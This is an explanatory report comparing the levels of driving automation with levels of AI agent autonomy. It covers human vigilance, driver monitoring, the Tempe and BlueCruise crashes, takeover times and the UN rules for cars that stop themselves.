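# The unstable middle between assisted and full autonomy in driving automation and AI agents

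## What lies between assisted and full autonomy?

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to do part or all of the driving over a sustained stretch of road. It ranges from cars with cruise control or lane keeping, which a person still drives, to taxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Cars in between do most of the driving but still need a person, either to watch the road throughout or to take over when the car signals. AI agents are programs built on language models that pursue a goal by taking actions such as running commands or editing files. They cover a similar range, from tools that suggest the next line of code to tools that finish a job with nobody watching.

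Many people think products between assistance and full autonomy cannot last, because safety, money or liability will push each of them back toward plain assistance or on toward full autonomy. Whether this unstable-middle claim is true depends a good deal on what "the middle" means, and the car industry has the most exact vocabulary for defining it.

### One motorway trip at three levels

The vocabulary comes from J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE, an association of engineers, first issued the standard in 2014 and last revised it in April 2021, jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. The standard defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive wherever a typically skilled person could). The levels differ in how they divide three jobs between person and machine: controlling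 steering and speed, watching the road and reacting to what is on it, and dealing with a failure. The levels do not cover choosing the destination.

Suppose a driver joins a motorway, switches on a driving feature, stays on the motorway for an hour and leaves at an exit. On the way, a load falls off the lorry ahead, one of the car's radar sensors fails, and the police divert traffic around a crash.

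At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the person watches the road and remains the driver. If the car does not react to the falling load, the failed radar or the crash scene, the driver must, even without a warning. In an interview published by SAE International, *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee responsible for the standard, said that a driver using Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free Level 2 system, must be ready to take over "with or without notice at any time".

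At Level 3 the car also watches the road, and the person may turn to something else. The car must now handle the falling load itself. Wendling reasoned that nobody can sensibly hand an emergency to a person who is not looking, so the car has to manage everything urgent on its own. She added that German law already requires this. When the radar fails, by contrast, the car slows down, issues a takeover request (SAE's term is "request to intervene") and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person returns to the wheel. The car also issues a request for the diversion around the crash, and the person takes over and drives through it.

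At Level 4, the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may sleep. If the radar fails, the car pulls out of traffic and stops by itself. If the Level 4 feature works only on the motorway, the car alerts the person to resume driving as it nears the exit. SAE does not count this alert as a request to intervene, because the car will stop safely by itself even if the person stays asleep.

| | Level 2 (supervised driving) | Level 3 (conditional automation) | Level 4 (driverless within limits) |
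|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers, brakes and accelerates | Car | Car | Car |
| Who watches the road and reacts | Driver, with limited help from the car | Car | Car |
| Who acts when the system fails or reaches its limits | Driver, at once and perhaps without warning | Person in the driver's seat, after a takeover request | Car |
| What the person may do meanwhile | Supervise | Turn to other things, but stay able to respond | Sleep |

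A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as roads, speeds, weather and times of day. The domain matters as much as the level. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 car that can handle open roads, mixed traffic and rain is harder to engineer. For this reason, SAE International treats the levels as names for different divisions of labour and warns against reading them as a ranking.

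"Fallback" is the response to a failure or to the end of the operational design domain, and the "minimal risk condition" is the stable, stopped state in which a fallback can end, preferably out of traffic. Some Level 3 cars can reach this state alone when there is an empty hard shoulder beside them. They may not be able to on a bridge without a shoulder, and they remain at Level 3 because reaching it isn't guaranteed. If the person never answers the takeover request, such a car may stop in its lane with the hazard lights on.

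Level 4 cars may still need human help. If a driverless car is stuck behind a double-parked van and can't pass without crossing into the oncoming lane, it can signal staff in an operations centre. If they send instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, this is remote assistance, and the car remains at Level 4. If they steer it past the van with a joystick, Wendling said, they are driving remotely and the car is at Level 3.

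All these levels are based on the role the manufacturer intends the person to have, regardless of whether people perform it. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when it carries a safety driver, an employee who watches and intervenes during testing. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still assigned the role of standing by.

### Constant watch and on call

The middle contains two such jobs. A Level 2 driver is on constant watch. The *Automation safeguards test and rating protocol* from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, requires the system to ensure that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are either on the wheel or ready to grab it. A Level 3 user is on call and has to be receptive to takeover requests and to faults that any driver would feel, such as a burst tyre. SAE International explains the difference between being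 receptive and monitoring with the example of a telephone, which someone can hear and pick up without having been monitoring it.

People can fail at constant watch and at being on call for different reasons. Someone keeping constant watch has to stay attentive through long periods in which nothing happens, while someone on call has to leave whatever they were doing and take over quickly and competently. Evidence that people are bad at one of these jobs does not by itself show that they are bad at the other.

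Marketing blurs this line. *Leveling Up* (Shapiro, 2019), a post on the chipmaker NVIDIA's blog, promoted "Level 2+" as a step beyond ordinary Level 2. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, uses the same term, and The Autopian's *PSA* complains that Mercedes-Benz has called its newest supervised system "Level 2++". SAE defines neither term, and its standard rules out fractional levels.

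In practice, the plus signs usually mean more capability under the same supervision. S&P Global, whose mobility division forecasts the car market, uses "Level 2+" for hands-free systems that can change lanes and, in some cases, handle city streets. *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), an article in the Hungarian motoring magazine Vezess, connects "Level 2++" with new United Nations rules that allow a car to start changing lanes or overtaking without the driver's approval. The driver is still responsible if the manoeuvre causes a crash. In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, proposed that "Level 2+" should cover any Level 2 feature that can also turn at a junction or take a slip road, and that regulators should treat such features like Level 3.

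*AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (Huang, 2026) describes an industry concentrating on Level 2+ systems that mimic Level 3 performance. The ride may feel like Level 3, but the driver still has to watch the road.

### The same roles around an AI agent

AI agents have no standard of comparable standing, though there are proposals. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines an agent as a software system that includes one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design the agent to work without its user's involvement. On this definition, autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. The essay's scale has five roles for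 the user. An operator directs the work, a collaborator shares it, and a consultant guides it, while an approver or observer mostly leaves the agent to work alone.

A coding task illustrates the roles that matter for the comparison with cars. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a fault that locks some customers out of an online shop. The agent has to read the code, edit several files, install a missing package, run the tests and put the repaired version on the live site. The developer can supervise the agent in at least four ways.

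- **Approving each action.** Before every edit and every command the agent shows a permission prompt and waits for a yes or no.
- **Answering when the agent asks.** The agent works alone until it lacks a password, say, or reaches a step that the developer has reserved, such as touching the live site. This is the essay's "approver".
- **Reviewing finished work.** The agent runs under auto-approval, so that it acts without asking each time, and delivers a complete set of changes. The developer reads them before any of them goes live.
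- **No review.** The agent repairs the site and publishes the result. The developer has a log and perhaps an off-switch, as the essay's "observer" does.

A user who approves each of an agent's actions is closest to a driver who must watch the road constantly, although the agent waits for each approval, which a car at motorway speed cannot do. A user who answers only when the agent asks is like a driver on call to take over. An agent that works without review resembles a Level 4 car. Reviewing finished work has no real counterpart in driving, because nobody can inspect a drive before it takes effect.

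In both fields, the weak point of the on-call arrangement is that the machine must call for help at the right moment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists as an open problem how an agent can reliably identify which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. In the 2022 post *What Happens After the Industry's JohnnyCab Adventure?*, Koopman counted the car's version of this problem, recognizing when it does not know what to do, as part of the hardest problem in designing automated vehicles.

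### Three versions of the unstable-middle claim

The claim that the middle is unstable is hard to refute when stated loosely. Every product goes off the market eventually, and a believer can always say that the ones still on sale have yet to be pushed out. A believer can also defend the claim by changing labels. When a carmaker drops Level 3 and sells Level 2+ instead, the move confirms the claim if Level 2+ counts as "assistance", but otherwise the product has only moved within the middle. This report counts both levels as the middle because both need a person who watches or stands by. A product at either level that stays on sale through several generations, gains users and earns money would therefore count against the claim.

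The safety version holds that people cannot do the job that the automation leaves them. Koopman argues that when drivers must watch constantly, the problem worsens as the technology improves, because drivers who see fewer mistakes pay less attention. A more reliable system can therefore produce more crashes overall. Drivers also have to watch the car as well as the road. If a fire engine is stopped in the lane ahead, they must decide how long to wait to see whether the car will brake. Drivers who only have to take over on request need enough time to do so. Under SAE's definition, a Level 3 car must keep driving for at least several seconds after requesting a takeover. Koopman suggests that a nearly self-driving Level 2+ car would need to allow 10 or 30 seconds, sometimes more.

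If this version is right, crashes with a late or absent human response will persist as the systems get better, and reminders and driver-facing cameras will not solve the problem. Users of AI agents will likewise approve prompts without reading them. The evidence against it would be a supervised car that crashed less often than comparable cars without the feature on the same roads, and kept that advantage as the automation improved. Koopman knew of no credible evidence for this in 2022, but he also pointed out that American crash reports did not include miles driven, so nobody outside the companies could calculate a reliable crash rate to support either conclusion. The argument also has a gap, because a dangerous product can sell well for years if no regulator, court, insurer or buyer acts on its poor safety.

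The commercial argument is that a Level 3 system costs more than it is worth. A Level 3 car must carry its own backup, which *Zašto razvoj autonomne vožnje preskače s razine 2 na razinu 4?*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Mreža, describes as additional sensors, parallel computing and safety systems for braking and steering. In a Level 2+ car the driver is the backup, at no cost to the maker. For the extra money, the Level 3 buyer gets free time, but only inside the operational design domain. According to S&P Global, the first European systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways.

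The commercial version predicts few buyers and early withdrawals for cars that put a person on call, and BMW and Mercedes-Benz are retreating from Level 3. The argument is much weaker against systems that need constant watch, which are cheap to build and usable every day. According to S&P Global Mobility, the industry has adopted Level 2+ "as a destination in itself", with many companies shying away from Level 3 and others working directly on Level 4. The firm forecasts that from 2026 to 2030 Level 2+ will grow much faster than Level 3 and become the mainstream. If that happens and the sales are profitable, half of the middle will have proved commercially viable. The forecast doesn't establish that profit, however, and the case against Level 3 may also date quickly, since S&P expects cheaper sensors and better software to make later attempts more viable. For agents, the corresponding prediction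 is that checking the work will take more time than the agent saves.

The legal version of the argument is that responsibility cannot be split cleanly between a person and a machine that share a task. Level 2 has an apparently clear rule, that the driver is responsible for everything. Koopman objects that this rule blames drivers for failing at something people cannot do, and he uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for designs in which a human takes the blame for a fault in the automation. At Level 3, according to S&P, the manufacturer is liable while the system drives. Responsibility is harder to assign during the handover. If the car crashes six seconds after its takeover request, when the person has just put their hands back on the wheel, it is unclear who was driving.

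Disputes would then probably cluster around those seconds, and manufacturers would probably prefer products that make one side wholly responsible. A rule that assigned responsibility for each moment of a trip to one party would count against the legal version if courts could apply it without long argument, insurers could price the risk, and companies kept selling under it. But legal pressure need not drive products out of the middle. S&P says carmakers favour Level 2+ partly because the driver remains liable. If so, the law is helping to keep products that require constant supervision on the market.

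## Why do people stop watching a system that rarely fails?

A driver on constant watch spends almost the whole journey waiting for something that does not happen. Psychologists call this kind of task vigilance, and studied it decades before cars could steer themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance research (1950) as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching something effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

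The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to motorway driving, where traffic, bends and signs give a driver plenty to look at. But a Level 2 car rarely makes a mistake, so a driver may watch the road for many hours without having to correct one.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. In these plants a computer kept the process steady and an operator stood by in case it failed.

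She argues that a designer who thinks people are unreliable automates every task a machine can do and leaves the operator with the tasks nobody knows how to automate. The operator's job is then mostly to check that the automatic system works and to take over when it doesn't.

People can't stay vigilant long enough to check a plant reliably, so it needs an automatic alarm. Somebody then has to notice when the alarm is faulty, but an operator who has seen the system run acceptably for a long time will not watch it effectively. Operators were traditionally required to keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

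Even an operator who stays alert cannot follow each of the plant computer's decisions in real time. The plant uses a computer because it controls the process better than a person can, working faster and taking more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from a computer doesn't have that time. Something has probably also gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

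Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested simulators or a short period of manual control in every shift. She thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds and without warning. In her view, engineers should not build the plant if they couldn't provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

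Bainbridge's argument about lost skill applies less to cars, because most Level 2 drivers still drive by hand regularly. Anyone who can drive can also see whether the car is drifting out of its lane, and a stopped vehicle on a motorway may be visible for several seconds before a crash. But those seconds help only a driver who is looking, so Bainbridge's argument about monitoring applies better.

### Complacency and lost awareness

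*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), defines automation complacency as a decline in performance caused by inadequate monitoring of an automated system. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial plants and among air traffic controllers, and investigators have found it in air crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency is worse in complex tasks, and people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail.

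The expectation behind complacency can be reasonable, even though the word suggests a character flaw. Someone who has checked a system a thousand times and found no problems has good reason to expect none the next time. A person who approves an AI agent's actions all day could have the same reason.

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. The operators Bainbridge described built it up in the half hour before a shift. A driver who loses it may notice that something is wrong but not know what to do. Google ran into this problem when it had employees try out its self-driving cars.

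*The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), a blog post on supervised driving, describes a crash involving Raffi Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving division, where his team trained drivers on when and how to intervene. He later used Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, for about three years. During one turn, the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. Krikorian turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a wall. He remembers those seconds only hazily and doesn't know what the software was doing, so it is unclear whether the software or his own steering caused the crash. Despite his expertise in taking over from automated systems, he couldn't do it in time.

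### How a better machine can make a worse pair

A simple calculation shows how much a driver's inattention can cancel out improvements in the machine:

*Unhandled failures per mile = situations needing intervention per mile × chance that the driver misses one*

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from measurements.

| Situations needing intervention | Share the driver misses | Unhandled failures |
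|---|---|---|
| One per 100 miles | 1% | One per 10,000 miles |
| One per 1,000 miles | 50% | One per 2,000 miles |
| One per 10,000 miles | 50% | One per 20,000 miles |
| One per 10,000 miles | 10% | One per 100,000 miles |
| One per 1,000,000 miles | 100% | One per 1,000,000 miles |

At 60 mph, a driver whose car needs help once per 100 miles has to step in about every 100 minutes. If the car needs help once per 10,000 miles, that becomes about every 167 hours. Suppose the first driver misses 1% of these situations and the second misses half. The second car needs help 100 times less often, but the car and driver together are only twice as safe.

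An intermediate machine can even be less safe than a cruder one. If the car needs help once per 1,000 miles and the driver already misses half of the cases, unhandled failures are five times as common as with the cruder machine. This is how a more reliable system could produce more crashes, as Koopman warned. If the car needs help only once per million miles, however, even a sleeping driver leaves only one unhandled failure per million miles. On these numbers, unhandled failures are most common when the machine is good enough for its driver to stop watching but still needs the driver's help.

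The calculation assumes that all unhandled failures are equally harmful, although some end in a scraped kerb and others in a death. It also assumes that the driver never causes trouble by intervening when the car is right. It applies one miss rate to every situation, but engineers may fix the easy failures first, leaving those that a person also finds hard to spot. The most important assumption is that the miss rate rises as failures become rarer. Vigilance research and the findings on complacency support the direction, but they don't establish the 50% figure. If drivers with the better machine missed only 10%, driver and car together would be ten times as safe as with the cruder machine.

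### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was in effect a Level 4 prototype. Uber meant it to drive itself on a mapped route while a safety driver watched constantly.

The NTSB found that the safety driver's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

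The car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and ignored her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such situations, in case the alarm was false and to give the safety driver time to take control. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash.

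The safety driver was better prepared to keep constant watch than most car owners are. She had completed three weeks of training, Uber had forbidden phone use, and a camera faced her. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. But she had completed the same 11.2-mile loop 73 times in autonomous mode.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also faulted Uber, which had cut its crews from two people to one about five months before the crash and whose supervisors rarely reviewed the camera footage. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement.

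The Tempe crash doesn't fit Mackworth's findings well, though it is often treated as a textbook vigilance failure. The operator was already streaming a show when the car reached public roads, which looks more like a decision not to watch the road than a decline in attention over time. A single crash also isn't enough to calculate a miss rate. Uber employed 254 vehicle operators in Tempe, and because supervisors seldom checked the footage, the company had little way of knowing how many others streamed shows on the job.

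### What drivers do in cars they own

Studies of ordinary drivers also find that they look away more when a system is helping them. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) cites studies in real traffic, including some by Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in which drivers handled phones and in-car devices more when using Level 2 systems than when driving manually. Other studies it cites found that drivers' glances away from the road also lasted longer.

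*The Handoff Problem (Updated)* quotes Krikorian citing another IIHS study, in which drivers were over six times more likely to look at a phone after a month of using adaptive cruise control. Adaptive cruise control manages only speed and following distance, so those drivers still had to steer. The figure is a ratio, however, so phone use may still have been rare. Comparisons with manual driving are also hard to interpret, because drivers may switch automation on where the road is easy and they would look away more anyway. More phone use is a plausible cause of crashes, but these studies do not count crashes.

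The 2026 NTSB report examines two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on mapped motorways. A camera on the steering column tracks where the driver is looking, and the car gives a first alert after the driver has looked away for five continuous seconds.

In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced at the road after each look, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. (Elsewhere, the report gives his total time looking at the road as no more than 0.4 seconds.) A 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to reset the alert timer, and the system classified him as attentive. He had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of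 the last 30 seconds.

Ford had designed the car's cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for vehicles its sensors had only detected standing still, because it might otherwise brake hard for signs or bridges. The company also told investigators that it wouldn't expect the emergency braking to respond to a stationary vehicle in conditions like those in San Antonio. The driver therefore had to deal with a known weakness that the owner's manual did not spell out.

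The second crash took place in Philadelphia on 3 March 2024, when a Ford travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit two stationary cars and killed their drivers. The automation was one of several causes, since the Ford's driver had also been drinking and was probably using her phone.

Neither crash shows how often BlueCruise drivers miss a hazard, and American crash statistics are little help. Federal rules do not require cars to record whether a Level 2 system was on, and Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 incidents, about 85% of the total, while nine carmakers reported fewer than ten each. The NTSB suspects that much of this gap comes from how companies learn about crashes, since Tesla's cars transmit the necessary data automatically. The counts therefore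 cannot show which systems are safer, or whether supervised driving is safer than driving by hand.

### Can a camera keep the driver watching?

Carmakers mainly address complacency by monitoring the driver. Older systems measure the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply without looking at the road. Cameras directly track where the driver's eyes and head are pointing. How well they work depends on what the carmaker counts as distraction, and Ford's definition was lenient.

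Euro NCAP, the European body that rates new cars for safety, sets a stricter standard for its top ratings. Its protocol calls for an alert after three seconds of looking away. It also adds up short glances and treats a driver as distracted if they total ten seconds in any 30. The driver has to look at the road for two seconds to reset the clock. The San Antonio driver would have counted as distracted under these criteria.

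It is less clear that another alert would have saved anyone. The Ford had already issued alerts to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and after the second one the driver went back to the screen. BlueCruise could slow the car if a driver ignored a series of alerts, but a short glance at the road ended the series. A stricter system would need consequences that a driver couldn't cancel with a glance.

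In the Philadelphia crash, the camera recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds, but a still image showed her holding a rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators had a test driver in the same position look directly at a phone held there. The system consistently classified him as looking at the road, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. Euro NCAP now tests for phones near the top of the wheel, and IIHS checks whether systems notice a driver holding a phone-shaped object.

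Such tests check whether a system can recognise certain behaviour, usually staged, but don't measure how many crashes it prevents. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024, and the requirement extends to all new cars from July 2026. America has no equivalent standard. In November 2025 its road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, presented early results from its research on driver monitoring. The NTSB has urged the agency to require systems that count repeated glances and recognise phones in the driver's line of sight.

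Even a camera that tracked a driver's eyes perfectly would not measure attention. The NTSB distinguishes deliberate misuse, such as watching a video, from unintentional disengagement, such as letting the mind wander. A camera can catch a driver watching a video but may miss one who is daydreaming, since a daydreaming driver can face forward with both eyes open. Bainbridge's operators similarly wrote down numbers without noticing them. Ford's camera system also wasn't designed to detect drowsiness or intoxication.

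After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera that alerted the safety driver and sent a report to a supervisor, put a second person back in the car, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. Those measures are practical for a test fleet, but a private owner has no supervisor and often no passenger. For private cars, the safety version of the unstable-middle claim therefore depends heavily on how far monitoring can hold down the miss rate as the automation improves. The Ford crashes are strong evidence against a five-second timer that a glance can reset, but much weaker evidence against the stricter European rules.

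## How quickly can a driver take back control?

A Level 3 driver may look away from the road instead of having to stay attentive for hours. The main risk then comes in the few seconds after a takeover request, when someone who has been watching a film has to start driving again.

### One takeover at 130 km/h

Suppose a Level 3 car is doing 130 km/h on a motorway while its driver watches a film. Roadworks ahead have removed the lane markings, which puts that stretch outside the operational design domain. The car detects the roadworks, stops the film and issues a takeover request with a light and a sound. The driver looks up, finds the cones, checks the mirrors and sees a lorry in the next lane. The driver deliberately brakes or steers only after this, and then needs several more seconds to slow down, move over and settle the car in the new lane.

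Takeover time covers the first part of this sequence, from the request to the first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that researchers usually count an input as deliberate once the steering wheel has turned more than two degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10%. Some studies end the measurement earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Drivers take longer to work out what is happening in some situations than in others, but the time they take to grab the wheel changes little, perhaps because doing so is largely a reflex, so the reviewers decided against that measure.

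The second part of the sequence has to fit into whatever time is left, which the review calls the takeover buffer:

*Time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer*

If the car gives seven seconds and the driver's first input comes after three, four seconds remain for braking or changing lanes.

### An average with a long tail

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues' meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each mean covers a group of drivers, so individual times must vary even more. The distribution also has a long tail of slow times, so a car designed around the average would give some drivers far too little time.

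| | Seconds | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in manufacturers' road tests | 1.14 | 19 m | 41 m |
| Average in the meta-analysis | 2.72 | 45 m | 98 m |
| Time budget common in experiments | 7 | 117 m | 253 m |
| Shortest wait before a car normally stops itself under UN rules | 10 | 167 m | 361 m |
| Slowest mean in the meta-analysis | 19.79 | 330 m | 715 m |

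Traffic accounts for some of the variation. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. The warning signal also matters. Yoon and colleagues (2019) found that drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual warning and 1.88 seconds when the car added a vibration. One study in the review found that older drivers were slower, but another found no significant difference by age.

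Zhang and colleagues found that drivers are generally slower to take back control when the car gives them more time, so some of the slow averages may come from drivers who saw no reason to hurry rather than drivers who struggled.

The 1.14-second average comes from data that Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi published in 2019, covering 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose own averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These were road tests, in which a trained driver normally watches constantly, ready to intervene. That driver doesn't have to put aside a film or work out what the surrounding traffic is doing, so the average is weak evidence of how fast an owner on call would respond.

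Simulators have different weaknesses. Participants can't get hurt, which may make them slower or more careless than they would be on a road. But they also know a request is coming, which may make them faster. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) put 57 people through nine takeovers each, and every request came 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began. An owner might go weeks without one. It is therefore hard to say whether simulator times are too long or too short for real Level 3 driving.

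### Why a quick response can be a poor one

Drivers given less time to take over respond faster but often drive worse. In Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers given five seconds made their first input after 2.10 seconds on average, compared with 2.89 seconds for those given seven seconds. The review links short time budgets to overreactions and poorer control. Gold and colleagues also found that even drivers given seven seconds, which remains a common time budget in experiments, had a poor grasp of the situation.

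Researchers don't agree on how to measure a good takeover, and the review found 38 indicators in use. One is the smallest gap, in seconds, between the car and a collision. A large gap doesn't necessarily mean the takeover was safe, because the driver may have braked violently to achieve it.

In the 2025 simulator study, the car drove at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while participants did a memory task. Seven seconds before it would have reached a crash in its lane, the car beeped three times and prompted them to take over. All of them avoided the crash, but in denser traffic they braked harder, steered more sharply and felt less safe. Those who completed the avoiding action within a second of their first input tended to perform poorly, which Liang and colleagues attributed to rushed control or overreaction.

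They also found that takeover buffers of five to six seconds gave the best results. But every driver had the same seven seconds, so those with a buffer of five or six seconds were the ones who had responded within one or two. The study cannot separate the benefit of extra time from the skill of people who respond quickly, and it does not show that slow drivers would do equally well if the car alerted them earlier.

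### Can a car give too much warning?

The review describes the effect of the time budget as an inverted U. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. Results improve as the budget grows, then level off, because a driver who already understands the situation gains little from another ten seconds. The review predicts a slow decline with even longer budgets, because a driver who looks up and sees an ordinary road may take the request for a false alarm and go back to watching a film.

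The evidence that more warning time helps is much stronger than the evidence that too much does harm. The review tabulates eleven studies of fixed time budgets, whose recommendations run from 5 to 15 seconds. Eight of them recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one, so they could hardly have found the point at which more time does harm. Wan and Wu (2018) tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and recommended 10, but they were looking for an efficient takeover as well as a safe one. In another study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The decline that the review describes with longer budgets is mostly in comfort and efficiency, while safety stays high. False alarms could still make long warnings dangerous, but the studies in the table don't establish how long is too long.

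Liang and colleagues conclude from the variation that the car should adapt the time budget to the driver and the traffic. It would predict the takeover time and add a buffer. It could base the prediction on traffic density, sensors in the wheel and pedals, and a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. Wearable heart-rate monitors might help detect mental workload, but movement disturbs their readings.

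The simulator study turned this into a rule. The car adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to three seconds and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. A driver expected to need two seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one expected to need five would get 10.30. Oddly, the total drops just past the three-second threshold. A driver expected to need 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds, while a slightly slower driver, expected to need 3.1 seconds, would get only 8.40.

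On average, the rule came 13% closer than a fixed seven-second budget to the time participants said they wanted. That is a modest gain over a weak baseline, because participants generally wanted more than seven seconds, and a longer fixed budget might have done as well. Nobody in the experiment drove with an adaptive budget. An adaptive budget is also limited by how early the car can detect a hazard. If fog hides the roadworks until they are 150 metres away, a car at 130 km/h will reach them in about four seconds.

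### What the car must do if nobody answers

Regulators require the car to give the driver a minimum time to take over and to be able to stop by itself if the driver doesn't. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, the form of Level 3 driving that carmakers have put on motorways. Its first version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes while bringing itself to a stop.

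The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, it must come as soon as the car detects the problem. The car keeps driving after it issues the demand. Within four seconds, it must strengthen the warning and, if it is moving, add a vibration or another signal the driver can feel.

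If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it switches on the hazard lights and slows to a halt. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before beginning, except in a severe failure, when it may begin at once. It should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 130 km/h needs about nine seconds and 163 metres to stop. If it holds its speed for the first ten seconds, it travels about 524 metres between the demand and stopping.

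The United Nations rules also require the car to check that the driver is able to respond to a demand. The car must issue a demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a conscious head movement, in every 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it must warn the driver and then issue a demand within 15 seconds. A driver who passes out could therefore travel for 55 seconds or more, almost two kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop.

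In a normal handover, the system switches off only once the driver has taken hold of the wheel in response to a demand and is either looking at the road or mirrors or has their head turned towards the driving task. But a driver who is holding the wheel can also switch the system off by braking or by steering firmly enough, and a startled driver may do so.

### Is such a car nearly Level 4?

A car that meets these rules doesn't depend on its driver in the way the simulator experiments suggest. Participants in the 2025 study had to steer around a crash in their lane, but under Regulation 157 the car itself must be able to stop in time for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed the system operates at. If a collision is imminent, it must brake as hard as necessary or swerve. A driver who needs 15 seconds rather than ten can still take over while the car is slowing down.

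The self-stopping rule is therefore a good solution for unanswered requests, and it makes the slowest drivers much less dangerous. It helps less when a driver takes over quickly but badly. Automatic emergency braking must stay on after the handover, but the driver does the rest of the driving.

The regulation also requires the car to recognise every situation in which it must hand back control, the problem Koopman found so hard. A car that misreads the road without detecting the error will neither request a takeover nor stop, and at Level 3 nobody is required to be watching.

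The car must also choose the safest stopping place it can reach, but that may still be its own lane. Both Ford crashes described earlier involved stationary vehicles on a fast road. Stopping on a motorway may be the best response to a rare failure, but it would be a poor way to handle every stretch of roadworks.

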